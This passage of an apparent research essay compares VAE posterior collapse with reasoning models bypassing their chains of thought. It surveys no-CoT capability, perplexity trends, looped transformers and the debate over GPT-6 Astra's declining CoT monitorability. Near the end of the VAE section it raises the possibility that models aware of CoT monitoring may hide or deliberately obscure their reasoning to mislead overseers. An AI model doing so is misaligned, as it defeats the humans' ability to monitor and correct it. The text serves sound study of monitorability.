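where β is the weight on the KL term (1 in the ordinary ELBO) and η² is the decoder's noise variance. For data with a mean of zero, the values of θ are the variances of what remains of *y* after the best linear prediction from *x*. The rule is therefore the same as for the linear VAE, except that it applies only to the part of the output that the input does not predict. The best encoder also subtracts that prediction, so *z* carries information only about the remainder.

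Suppose *y* is a single number with variance 4, and both β and η² are 1. If *r* is the correlation between *x* and *y*, then θ = 4(1 − *r*²), and the latent variable carries ½ log₂ θ bits when θ is above 1.

| Correlation between input and output | Variance left to explain (θ) | Information in *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.79 bits |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.26 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | none |

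The latent variable becomes useless well before the input predicts the output perfectly. At a correlation of 0.9, the input still leaves about a fifth of the variance in *y* unexplained, but the model treats that variance as noise.

The theorem uses linear correlation because the decoder is linear. Suppose *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and *y* = *x*². The input fully determines the output, but their correlation is zero. Since *x* doesn't help a linear decoder predict *y*, the decoder uses *z* if the noise is small enough. A decoder that could square numbers would need only *x*. How much *z* can add therefore depends on how much of the output the decoder can compute from the input, so a more capable decoder may bypass a channel that a weaker one needed.

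Dang and colleagues tested the linear result on nonlinear models that received the bottom-left quarter of a handwritten digit and produced the other three quarters. They trained separate models on the digits 1, 9 and 7. The 16 largest values of θ added up to 6.4 for the 1s, 13.4 for the 9s and 18.6 for the 7s. In line with the theorem, the models for the 1s had the most collapsed dimensions and those for the 7s had the fewest. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input, since θ would also be low if images of 1s varied less.

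Another of their experiments shows that the number of collapsed dimensions can be misleading. They trained two linear VAEs with five latent dimensions, using settings under which the decoder should need only two. Three dimensions collapsed when training could adjust the encoder's variance, but none did when they fixed the variance. According to the theory, an encoder with fixed variance can spread two dimensions' worth of signal across all five coordinates. Every coordinate then varies with the data, although the code still has only two independent signals.

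### Noisy gradients and loose bounds

Training a VAE involves sampling *z* at random, which adds noise to the gradients, the estimates of how each parameter should change. This noise disappears if the decoder ignores *z*. Melis and colleagues include the noise in a causal diagram of collapse. They argue that its disappearance favours collapse, because the usual training method tends to settle where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the loss.

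Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of sampling noise in a linear VAE, where they could also compute the exact gradient. They used all 1,000 training images in every update, so sampling *z* was the only source of noise. Training with exact gradients was faster and reached a final ELBO of 950.7, compared with 939.3 for sampled gradients. This shows that the noise harms training, but not that it causes collapse.

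The diagram also includes the gap between the ELBO and log *p*(*x*), which makes *z* look less useful than it is. Part of the gap arises because the encoder may be unable to represent the shape of the true posterior. Another part arises because one network has to handle every data point, and the rest arises because training hasn't yet found that network's best parameters, as with the lagging encoder. A poor encoder also makes the gradients noisier, which makes the encoder harder to train. Collapse removes the whole gap. If this account is right, tighter bounds and less noisy gradients should help prevent collapse, except when a model can fit the data equally well without *z*, which is the third cause in the diagram.

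*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) describes a similar feedback loop within each latent dimension. The encoder returns a mean and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives the mean plus noise scaled by σ. The KL term pulls σ towards 1, the prior's standard deviation, with a strength of 1/σ − σ. The reconstruction term pushes σ down, because noise makes reconstruction harder. If the push fades faster than the pull as σ approaches 1, a dimension whose σ drifts close to 1 can't recover. At σ = 0.9, for example, the pull is 0.21, while a push of (1 − σ)² would be only 0.01. As σ rises, less of the encoder's signal gets through the noise, which can weaken the push further.

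On a set of small colour photographs, the ratio of push to pull separated collapsed dimensions from active ones with 99.8% accuracy. But the boundary was at a ratio of about 0.006, while a simple balance of forces implies 1. The ratio is therefore a good diagnostic, but the balance-of-forces argument leaves out something important about how the encoder and decoder train together.

Demisse also trained a VAE whose decoder predicted each pixel from the true preceding pixels. Of its 512 latent dimensions, 378 collapsed. Demisse then reduced the noise that reached the decoder but still computed the KL term from the original, larger variance. No dimensions collapsed, and the decoder's output was about six times as sensitive to *z*. The two models had almost the same loss, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per colour value. The small difference is not good evidence that the modified model fits the data better,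 because using the larger variance understates the KL divergence of the less noisy code.

Demisse concludes that a sufficiently powerful downstream module will bypass any channel whose noise exceeds the signal it can carry, because that is the easier solution. All the experiments used VAEs, so the extension to other systems is a conjecture.

### Optimal and accidental collapse

Dai and colleagues distinguish five types of collapse, and in four of them the collapsed solution is the best one for the objective. The model may have more latent dimensions than it needs, and collapse of the extra ones is harmless. The developer may fix the noise variance too high. The decoder may be strong enough to model the data without *z*. Or the decoder may learn a separate noise level for each output, which lets it achieve an unlimited score by fitting one data point perfectly and ignoring *z* for the rest.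 In the fifth type, training gets stuck in a bad local optimum.

Collapse can also be optimal in a conditional VAE, when the input predicts the output so well that *z* has little to add. Collapse caused by a lagging encoder or noisy gradients is instead an accident of training. A loose bound can cause either kind. If the bound is loose because the encoder is undertrained, more training can fix it. If the encoder can't represent the true posterior, collapse may maximize the ELBO even though a model that used *z* would fit the data just as well.

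A developer can fix accidental collapse by training the same model better, for example by updating the encoder more often. Better training won't prevent optimal collapse and may make it happen more consistently, so the developer has to change the decoder's inputs, the model's noise assumptions, or the objective.

One way to test whether the objective or the training process causes collapse is to get a model to use *z* and then return to ordinary training. Junxian He and colleagues usually stopped the extra encoder updates within five passes through the data, and their models continued to use *z*, so collapse was not the only stable outcome of ordinary training. By contrast, when Lucas and colleagues temporarily reduced the weight on the KL term and then restored it, the latent variables typically collapsed again. This suggests that the objective favours collapse, although noisy gradients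 could also cause the relapse. The linear conditional VAE doesn't need this test because Dang and colleagues derived its best possible solution, which shows that a perfectly trained model ignores *z* when the input predicts the output well enough.

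## Does the argument carry over to written reasoning?

Like a conditional VAE, a reasoning model produces an output from an input and something in between, so its CoT might go unused in the same way. The argument needs four premises:

1. The CoT is a latent variable in the model's computation.
2. The model can still use the question directly when it writes the answer.
3. Training puts a price on using the CoT.
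4. As models improve, the benefit of the CoT falls below that price.

Researchers have published versions of the first two, and of the third for particular training methods. The fourth is an inference, and so is the conclusion that a CoT can collapse the way a VAE's latent variable does.

### A latent variable made of text

Let *x* be the question, *c* the CoT and *y* the answer. A model that samples a CoT and then an answer gives *y* the probability

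*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ_c *p*(*c*|*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*, *c*)

where the sum runs over every CoT the model might write. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, trained a language model to maximise the logarithm of this probability for correct answers. They had questions and answers but no worked solutions, so they treated the solution as an unobserved variable. For each question, their method samples a new CoT and keeps it if it leads to the correct answer. Otherwise it falls back on the last one that did. Training then makes the kept CoTs more probable.

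Ordinary reinforcement learning fits the same description. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derived an ELBO for written reasoning and analysed training that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They showed that each update moves the model's CoTs towards *p*(*c*|*x*, correct), the distribution of CoTs that lead to a correct answer. So the first premise holds even if the developer never thinks of the CoT as a latent variable.

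But the analogy is inexact. A VAE's encoder receives the data that the decoder has to rebuild, whereas a deployed reasoning model writes its CoT without seeing the answer. Its distribution over CoTs, *p*(*c*|*x*), therefore corresponds to the VAE's prior, and the deployed system has no encoder. Some training methods add one. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model to sample CoTs given both the question and the answer. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) warns that training on such CoTs can leave a model poorly prepared for deployment, when it has only the question.

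### What a collapsed CoT would look like

The non-identifiability theorem of Wang and colleagues still holds when the distributions are conditioned on a question *x*. The posterior *p*(*c*|*x*, *y*) over CoTs *c* equals the prior *p*(*c*|*x*) for every answer *y* only if each CoT the model might write leads to the same distribution over answers.

A collapsed CoT would still be fluent and relevant, because the prior is whatever text the model tends to write for that question, but it would look the same whatever the answer. The coding agent, for example, would write the same kind of paragraphs before repairing the function as before rewriting the tests.

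Phan and colleagues saw something close to this in a training method that they tried and rejected. A second model, the guide, saw the correct answer and proposed CoTs leading to it. In some runs, the guide learned to write almost exactly what the main model would have written from the question alone, then paste in the correct answer at the end, even if the reasoning had reached a different one. In one run, the KL divergence between the guide's text and the main model's was about 0.61 nats for the reasoning and 42.5 nats for the final-answer section, so nearly all the effect of seeing the answer was in the last few words. This run shows that written reasoning can collapse during training, but because the guide had the answer in its prompt, it doesn't show that the same happens in deployed models.

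Zhou and colleagues describe a similar risk, in which the guide leaks the answer into its reasoning. They trained their guide only on chains of thought that the main model had written without seeing the answer, and gave more weight to those that led to correct answers.

The VAE definition of collapse can also wrongly apply to a CoT that the model needs. Suppose a model can't multiply 17 by 24 without writing out the steps, but with a CoT it always reaches 408, by various routes. Every CoT it writes gives 408 a probability of 1, so the posterior equals the prior and the CoT counts as collapsed. Training on outcomes pushes models toward this state, in which every CoT leads to the correct answer.

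An ordinary VAE's bell-curve prior covers every latent value, so if the output distribution is the same for all of them, the decoder ignores the latent variable. But a reasoning model's prior covers only the texts that the model is likely to write. To find out whether the answer relies on the CoT, a tester has to go beyond those texts, for example by deleting the CoT or inserting an error. The statistical definition of collapse therefore doesn't carry over unchanged, and the rest of the argument has to be about reliance.

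### The question stays in view

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) include the side path in their graph of a reasoning model as an arrow directly from the question to the answer. A conditional VAE has the same arrow, from input to output. Dang and colleagues note that the latent variable in their linear model collapses completely if the output is identical to the input.

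Counting the line that states the answer as part of the CoT, as Phan and colleagues do in their main setup, moves the side path inside the CoT without closing it. A fixed rule then reads the answer from the end of the CoT, so the question makes no further difference once the CoT is complete. But the model still has the question in its context when it writes the answer line.

Some evidence suggests that models settle on answers early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' activations at the last token before the CoT. On most tasks, the classifiers predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Shifting the activations in the direction the classifier had found often flipped the answer,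 usually far more often than equally large shifts in unrelated directions did.

The models therefore had much of what they needed to choose an answer before they wrote any reasoning. This makes a bypass possible but doesn't show that one occurred, because the shifted activations could have changed the CoT, which could then have changed the answer.

### What it costs to use the CoT

The KL term in a VAE penalises information in the latent variable. The most obvious equivalent for a CoT is a length penalty. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as the reward for accuracy minus α times a function of length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. A CoT of 1,000 tokens then reduces the reward by 0.1, so writing it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten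 percentage points. Korbak and colleagues warn that such a penalty might lead a model to skip important reasoning steps. The penalty favours a short or empty CoT, whereas collapse to the prior would leave the text fluent.

Training can also penalise length by accident. In other runs of the method that Phan and colleagues rejected, the CoTs shrank until they were empty, although the objective had no explicit length term. The method weighted each correct CoT by a product of ratios, one per token. Each ratio was the token's probability under the main model divided by its probability under the guide. Most ratios were probably a little below 1, so longer CoTs usually got lower weights. If every ratio were 0.99, a CoT of 100 tokens would get a weight of 0.37, and one of 1,000 tokens would get 0.00004.

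Another possible price comes from keeping the model close to a reference model, usually the version from which training started. The objective is

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this objective is an ELBO. The reference model is the prior, and the reward plays the part of the evidence.

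Although this penalty resembles the one in a VAE, it rises as the model's text departs from what the reference model would write, whereas a VAE's penalty rises with the information that the latent variable carries about the data. Suppose half of the reference model's CoTs for some problem lead to the right answer. A model that writes only those CoTs incurs a penalty of 1 bit. If only one in eight leads to the right answer, the penalty is 3 bits. A model whose CoT distribution matches the reference incurs no penalty, however heavily its answer relies on the CoT.

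A KL penalty discourages reasoning that the reference model would be unlikely to write, but it has no direct effect on whether the answer depends on that reasoning. If the reference model usually writes a long derivation, the penalty even discourages the trained model from leaving it out once it is no longer needed. The trained model will therefore probably write a familiar-looking derivation, whether or not its answer depends on it. This is an inference from the form of the objective, but it matters for oversight because a monitor would see no change in the text if the answer stopped depending on the derivation.

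Some developers of reasoning models have dropped or loosened this penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to write long CoTs, omits it on the grounds that these models can diverge far from their starting point anyway. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the latest version of the model, so the prior changes during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps it, to stabilize training and preserve variety in the model's outputs, but resets the reference from time to time because the penalty can otherwise come to dominate training and shrink the updates.

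The analogy is weakest when training rewards only outcomes, with no KL or length penalty, because the objective then does not penalize the CoT. The situation resembles the tie in the two-bit example, where a sequential decoder does equally well with or without its latent variable. The objective neither pushes a model to abandon a CoT it no longer needs nor rewards it for continuing to rely on one.

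Even then, relying on the CoT could reduce accuracy. If the model can answer a question correctly 95% of the time without its CoT but makes a slip in 10% of its CoTs, it will be wrong more often when it follows the CoT faithfully. Training on outcomes would then favour giving less weight to the CoT. This would be similar to Demisse's finding that a decoder ignores a channel with too much noise, although it would happen without an explicit penalty for using the channel. This is a conjecture about reasoning models, and the effect would be weaker in a model that catches its own slips.

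### Computation instead of new facts

The latent variable in a VAE can give the decoder information it has no other way to get, such as which of two pictures to produce. A CoT written from the question alone can't do that. The question "What is 17 times 24?" already determines the answer, so writing out the steps adds no information about it. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), which trains a language model to generate short rationales while it predicts ordinary text, concedes that in principle these rationales offer no advantage over an optimal language model.

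Chains of thought (CoTs) help real models because these models have limited time and limited skill at using what the question implies. They help even though, in Shannon's terms, the CoT has zero mutual information with the correct answer once the question is known. Mutual information is therefore the wrong measure of the CoT's benefit, since it would imply that every model should ignore such CoTs.

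Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about *y* for a reader who has seen a text *t* is

*H*_V(*y*|*t*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*y*|*t*) over all rules *f* in V

where *f*(*y*|*t*) is the probability that a rule gives to the true *y*. The usable information in *t*, which they call V-information, is the amount by which seeing *t* lowers this uncertainty:

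*I*_V(*t* → *y*) = *H*_V(*y*) − *H*_V(*y*|*t*)

If V contains every possible rule, this quantity is Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues use encryption to illustrate the difference between Shannon information and usable information. A reader with unlimited computing power can recover the plain text from an encrypted message, so both versions carry the same Shannon information. An ordinary reader can use almost none of the information in the encrypted version. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though no processing can increase Shannon information.

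A CoT can do the same for a question. It might turn 17 × 24 into 340 + 68, which somebody who can add but not multiply can finish. Since the answering step already has the question, the benefit of the CoT is what it adds to it:

*H*_V(*y*|*x*) − *H*_V(*y*|*x*, *c*)

Applying the measure to CoTs in this way extends what Xu and colleagues did, but the measure fits this problem better than Shannon information does. It also distinguishes between a CoT's two readers, the model and the monitor, because V is different for each. A strong model may get almost nothing from a derivation that is very informative to a weaker monitor. The model's low reliance on a CoT therefore doesn't have to mean that the monitor can learn little from it.

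Anwar and colleagues use Shannon information for a different purpose, to study how much a CoT could help an ideal monitor identify some property of the model's answer. They prove that the CoT can help only if it and the answer share information that the question doesn't provide. This condition is not sufficient, because the shared information may be unrelated to the property. A CoT can also meet the condition by explaining an answer after the fact or quoting part of it.

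The theorem assumes an ideal monitor that knows exactly how the model behaves and has unlimited capacity. For the model that always reaches 408, such a monitor could predict the answer from the question, so the CoT would add nothing. A real monitor might not be able to multiply, so it could learn a lot from the CoT. The theorem is correct for an ideal monitor, but it can understate the value of a CoT to the monitors people actually use.

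### When the benefit falls below the price

The following numbers are invented. Each row gives the probabilities that a model assigns to the correct answer without and with its CoT. The benefit in bits is log₂ of the ratio of the second probability to the first.

| Without CoT | With CoT | Benefit of the CoT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.17 bits |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.36 bits |
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.03 bits |
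| 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.17 bits |

The CoT could be word for word the same in the first three rows, which differ only in how well the model can do without it. If using the CoT carried a penalty of 0.1 bits, it would be worth using in the first two rows but not in the third. In the last row, the model does better by ignoring the CoT. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative in this way for individual cases.

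Part of the fourth premise follows from the definitions. Xu and colleagues prove that adding rules to V can never raise *H*_V(*y*|*x*), the uncertainty that remains after reading the question. The benefit of a CoT can't exceed this uncertainty, because the most a CoT can do is remove all of it. So if a better model can use every rule its predecessor could and some new ones, the upper limit on the benefit of a CoT for a given set of questions stays the same or falls.

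The benefit of a CoT doesn't have to fall steadily as models improve. A model that is too weak to follow a derivation gains little from one, so improvement may first make the CoT more useful. A model might score 0.10 without a CoT and 0.12 with one, then improve to 0.40 and 0.90, and only later reach 0.88 and 0.90. The upper limit on the benefit also holds only for a fixed set of tasks, and people give better models harder tasks. The argument implies that the boundary between tasks that need a CoT and tasks that don't will move, but not that CoTs will become useless. How fast no-CoT capability is growing has to be measured.

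Reinforcement learning complicates the argument because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, training on a reward of 0 or 1 maximises the probability of a correct answer, whereas likelihood training maximises its logarithm. Suppose a CoT raises the chance of solving a very hard problem from 0.001 to 0.01. This raises the log-probability by 3.3 bits but the average reward by only 0.009. The length penalty of 0.1 from the earlier example would outweigh that gain in reward, even though the model clearly needs the CoT. A fixed penalty could therefore discourage reasoning on problems that the model can solve without it, as the VAE analogy predicts, and also on problems that the model almost always fails, which the analogy does not predict.

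The benefit of a CoT also varies a lot between tasks. Phan and colleagues tuned prompts for a medium-sized Google model from 2023. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 19.4% with a prompt tuned for direct answers and 77.7% with one tuned for CoTs. On 27 varied tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the averages were 70.4% and 76.7%. If using a CoT carried a penalty equal to ten percentage points of accuracy, it would still be well worth using on the mathematics problems, but not on average across the other tasks.

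In a VAE, a collapsed latent dimension is usually inactive across the whole dataset, so researchers can measure collapse by counting the collapsed dimensions. A reasoning model, however, can rely on its CoT for one question and bypass it for the next, so an average over many tasks could hide a complete bypass on the few that an overseer cares about.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

A VAE's encoder and decoder are normally separate networks, and the lagging-encoder explanation of collapse from He and colleagues depends on this. In a reasoning model, one network both writes and reads the CoT, so that explanation has no direct counterpart. But sharing weights creates a different problem, because training a model's final outputs to look good can also change how it writes its CoT, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

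Reasoning models also differ from VAEs at the start of training. A VAE's latent variable means nothing at first, so the encoder and decoder have to develop a code together. A reasoning model already has a working code, because pretraining on human text has taught it to continue a derivation from the steps written so far. Accidental collapse early in training should therefore be less likely than in a VAE.

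Pretraining also teaches a model to answer many questions directly, which works in the opposite direction. The collapse that Altabaa and Lafferty observed is an example. But their latent variable was a set of numbers with no meaning from pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether a model would stop using a channel it has already learned to use.

Finally, nothing in a VAE represents the person who inspects its latent variable. The decoder bypasses the variable when the penalty for using it outweighs the benefit, whether or not anyone is looking. Korbak and colleagues expect that more advanced models may become aware that someone is monitoring their CoTs, and may then keep some reasoning out of the text or deliberately obscure it. Such a model could mislead an overseer even on a hard task where the CoT carries no penalty and helps a lot, although the comparison with VAEs predicts no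 bypass in that case.

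## What models can do without writing their reasoning

A VAE's decoder is strong if it can model the data well without the latent variable. In a reasoning model, the counterpart to decoder strength is no-CoT capability, or what the model can do without writing any reasoning. As this capability grows, a CoT can add less on a fixed set of tasks, and the model could bypass its CoT on more of them. No-CoT capability rose sharply in 2026, at least in competition mathematics.

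### Time horizons without a CoT

To measure no-CoT capability, a tester turns off the model's reasoning and allows it to give only a final answer. Mathematics problems suit this test because the answer is often a single number, which leaves no room to work through the problem in the reply. Each problem comes with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. The tester then fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. A common choice is

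P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the problems are for people. The model itself may answer in seconds.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the success rates these horizons would imply if *b* were 1, a value chosen only for illustration.

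| Human time for the problem | Success with a 3.6-minute horizon | Success with a 30.9-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 78% | 97% |
| 10 minutes | 26% | 76% |
| 60 minutes | 6% | 34% |

A model can solve some problems beyond its horizon. With this curve, Astra would solve about a third of the problems that take a person an hour.

AISI warned that contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, may have inflated Astra's figure. The model may have recalled some answers instead of deriving them, and recalling an answer without a CoT is weak evidence that it could solve a new problem without one. AISI also had limited time for its tests.

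In December 2026, AISI published a broader report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI now puts Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes and those of the models it had tested earlier at 6 minutes or less. The human times behind these horizons are estimates for strong competition students. If the estimates were all double the true times, both horizons would halve and the ratio between them would stay the same. Contamination is a more serious problem for the comparison, because it could raise only Astra's score. The 40-minute figure avoids this problem only if it comes from problems that Astra could not have seen.

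### Perplexity and the strength of a decoder

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI is less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. Models' reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, and models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining has also made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

OpenAI followed this up in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and fourteen colleagues, 2026). The paper studied pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, using no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability. Lower perplexity in the pretrained model and some changes to the architecture improved no-CoT reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase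 CoT controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoTs as developers scale them up.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each token based on the ones before it. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log *p*(token | preceding tokens), and perplexity is its exponential. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes perplexity as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses text, one that doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. It therefore describes a model before that training has taught it to write long chains of thought.

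The same quantity measures the strength of a VAE's sequential decoder. A sequential decoder that ignores *z* is an ordinary language model, and its reconstruction loss per token is its log-perplexity. In the two-bit example, the separate decoder loses 1 bit per symbol without *z*, which is a perplexity of 2. The sequential decoder loses half a bit per symbol, a perplexity of about 1.4. Since no model's average loss can fall below the entropy of the data,

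largest possible saving from *z* = loss without *z* − entropy of the data

This is 1 bit for the separate decoder and zero for the sequential one. As a decoder's perplexity falls, the latent variable can contribute less.

Perplexity is plausibly linked to the value of a CoT, though less directly. Ordinary text contains many small problems without showing the working. When a document reads "17 × 24 =", a model has to predict 408 immediately, and it can only get better at this by memorising the answer or doing the multiplication internally. Pretraining therefore directly rewards no-CoT capability.

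Perplexity also depends on much else, so it is an imprecise measure of mental arithmetic. Suppose a model raises the probability of the correct answer, 408, from 0.01 to 0.5, and that 408 is a single token. The loss on that token falls by 5.6 bits, but the average loss over a 10,000-token document falls by less than 0.001 bits per token. Two models with nearly the same perplexity could therefore differ a lot in mental arithmetic.

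In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation between the perplexity of pretrained models and the no-CoT abilities of the finished models built from them. draganover concludes that lowering perplexity "reliably" increases what models can do without verbalising their reasoning, and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has. The correlation is a good reason to expect the next model with lower perplexity to be better at reasoning silently, but it is weaker evidence that perplexity is the cause, because newer models usually also differ from older ones in size, data and design.

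Perplexity has also begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. The figures are for code, so they don't directly show how much better the models became at predicting mathematics.

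### Serial depth

Architecture also limits what a model can do without a chain of thought. A transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write a token. This limit is its serial depth, and the necessity argument rests on it. Suppose a problem requires applying a rule 500 times in sequence, and each application takes one layer. A transformer with 100 layers needs five passes, so it writes four intermediate results before the answer.

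Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, point out that this limit has hardly changed. Frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier, while developers have increased the amount of reasoning models do when used by a factor of 10,000. Models have gained serial steps by running for longer, which the CoT makes possible.

A written token also holds far less information than the model's internal state. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that the top layer's state holds about 100,000 bits, while a token holds about 17, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of roughly 130,000. They regard this limit as waste, but it is useful to an overseer because each long chain of computation has to pass repeatedly through a small amount of text.

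Recurrent depth raises the limit. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before producing a token, feeding the internal state from the end of the loop back to the start. If the middle 50 of 100 layers run three times, the serial depth per token is 25 + 150 + 25 = 200. The 500-step problem then takes three passes and two written results instead of five passes and four. At a depth of 500, the model could answer without writing any intermediate results for a monitor to read.

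Real computations don't divide so neatly, and Vegesna and Dahal note that many layers in existing transformers contribute very little. They therefore estimate a model's effective depth by decoding a prediction after each block of layers and finding the point from which the predictions stay close to the final one. Doubling the number of layers that a token passes through may increase the useful serial computation by much less than a factor of two, but it may also let the model solve a problem that was just out of reach.

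Developers have commercial reasons to want more depth. With training methods designed for deeper networks, Vegesna and Dahal measured a 1.6-fold saving in training compute at 10²⁰ operations and projected a 3.1-fold saving at 10²⁶. The projection is much less certain than the measurement because it extends a fitted curve across six orders of magnitude. Vegesna and Dahal still recommend increasing depth and chain-of-thought reasoning together, at least until researchers can reliably put a model's internal reasoning into words.

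### The dispute over Astra

Two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth and that the technique could make some of its reasoning invisible. The report alarmed several safety researchers. Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW. He said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

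If that is right, Astra still depends on written tokens for long serial computations. A model with a depth of 200 per token can do twice as many serial steps as one with a depth of 100, whereas a CoT of 1,000 tokens multiplies the number of steps by about 1,000. Some critics who had feared that Astra reasoned mainly in its activations accepted this argument and softened their criticism. Others, including Greenblatt, worried about where the technique would lead, because a developer who loops layers can later loop them many more times.

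A second disagreement is about what caused the decline in monitorability. OpenAI's researchers attribute most of it to a jump in general capability, and say that neither the architecture nor direct training pressure on the CoT was a major cause. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, also doubts that looping caused the decline. He thinks it more likely that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, and so needs less written reasoning.

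Critics answer that the change is too large for this explanation. AISI measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes, while one commentator would have expected five to nine minutes based on Astra's general capabilities. The critics argue that something else must have contributed, such as recurrent depth, a change in training that OpenAI hasn't identified, or contamination of the test. Outsiders can't easily check because OpenAI doesn't offer a public version of Astra with reasoning turned off.

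Faster progress in pretraining weakens the critics' argument. They compare Astra, which came out in September 2026, with what earlier progress would have led them to expect. But in February of that year, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how poorly they predict text, began to improve about seven times faster. A model far above the trend for its release date could therefore be close to the trend for its perplexity.

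This doesn't prove OpenAI right, though, because architecture can affect perplexity. Vegesna and Dahal's savings come from deeper networks, which need less compute to reach the same loss. If looping helped Astra in the same way, part of the architecture's effect would show up as better pretraining. Pachocki and colleagues themselves found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. To separate the two causes, a developer could train looped and ordinary models to the same perplexity and compare their no-CoT horizons.

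General capability probably explains much of the rise, and recurrent depth may explain some of it. Developers could agree to limit looping with only a modest loss of efficiency. But if better pretraining is the main cause, slowing the rise would mean giving up better pretrained models, which is a much larger sacrifice.

### From "can do without" to "does do without"

A no-CoT test measures what a model can do without a CoT, but a bypass happens when the model has one. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems with a CoT and 40% without one. It needed the CoT for at least half of the problems. For the 40% it solved without one, the test doesn't show how the model uses a CoT when it has one. It might follow the CoT closely, use it to check an answer it has already reached, or ignore it.

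Comparing a model's performance with and without its chain of thought (CoT) can show only that the model needed to write something. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, cites evidence that models can benefit from meaningless filler tokens, because each extra position gives the network room for more parallel computation. To find out whether the content mattered, a tester also has to compare the real CoT with filler of the same length.

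In a VAE, the KL term penalizes using the latent variable, so a decoder that can do without it tends to ignore it. Training on outcomes alone has no such penalty, so a reasoning model could become able to do without its CoT and still use it. Testing whether it still uses its CoT requires studying its behaviour in ordinary use.

OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that the model uses some of its new ability to reason without writing the reasoning down. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote substantially shorter CoTs than Sol and produced notably more that were very short or empty. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline in CoT monitorability to these shorter, less informative CoTs, and writes that the model seems to have less tendency, and less need, to put its reasoning into words.

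An answer given with an empty CoT can't depend on written reasoning, but an answer given with a short CoT still might. Raschka is right that length by itself is poor evidence of a bypass. His example is GPT-5.6 Luna, which used 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, although nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. A model that leaves out its false starts may rely on every remaining line. AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models, so fewer words don't necessarily mean fewer steps.

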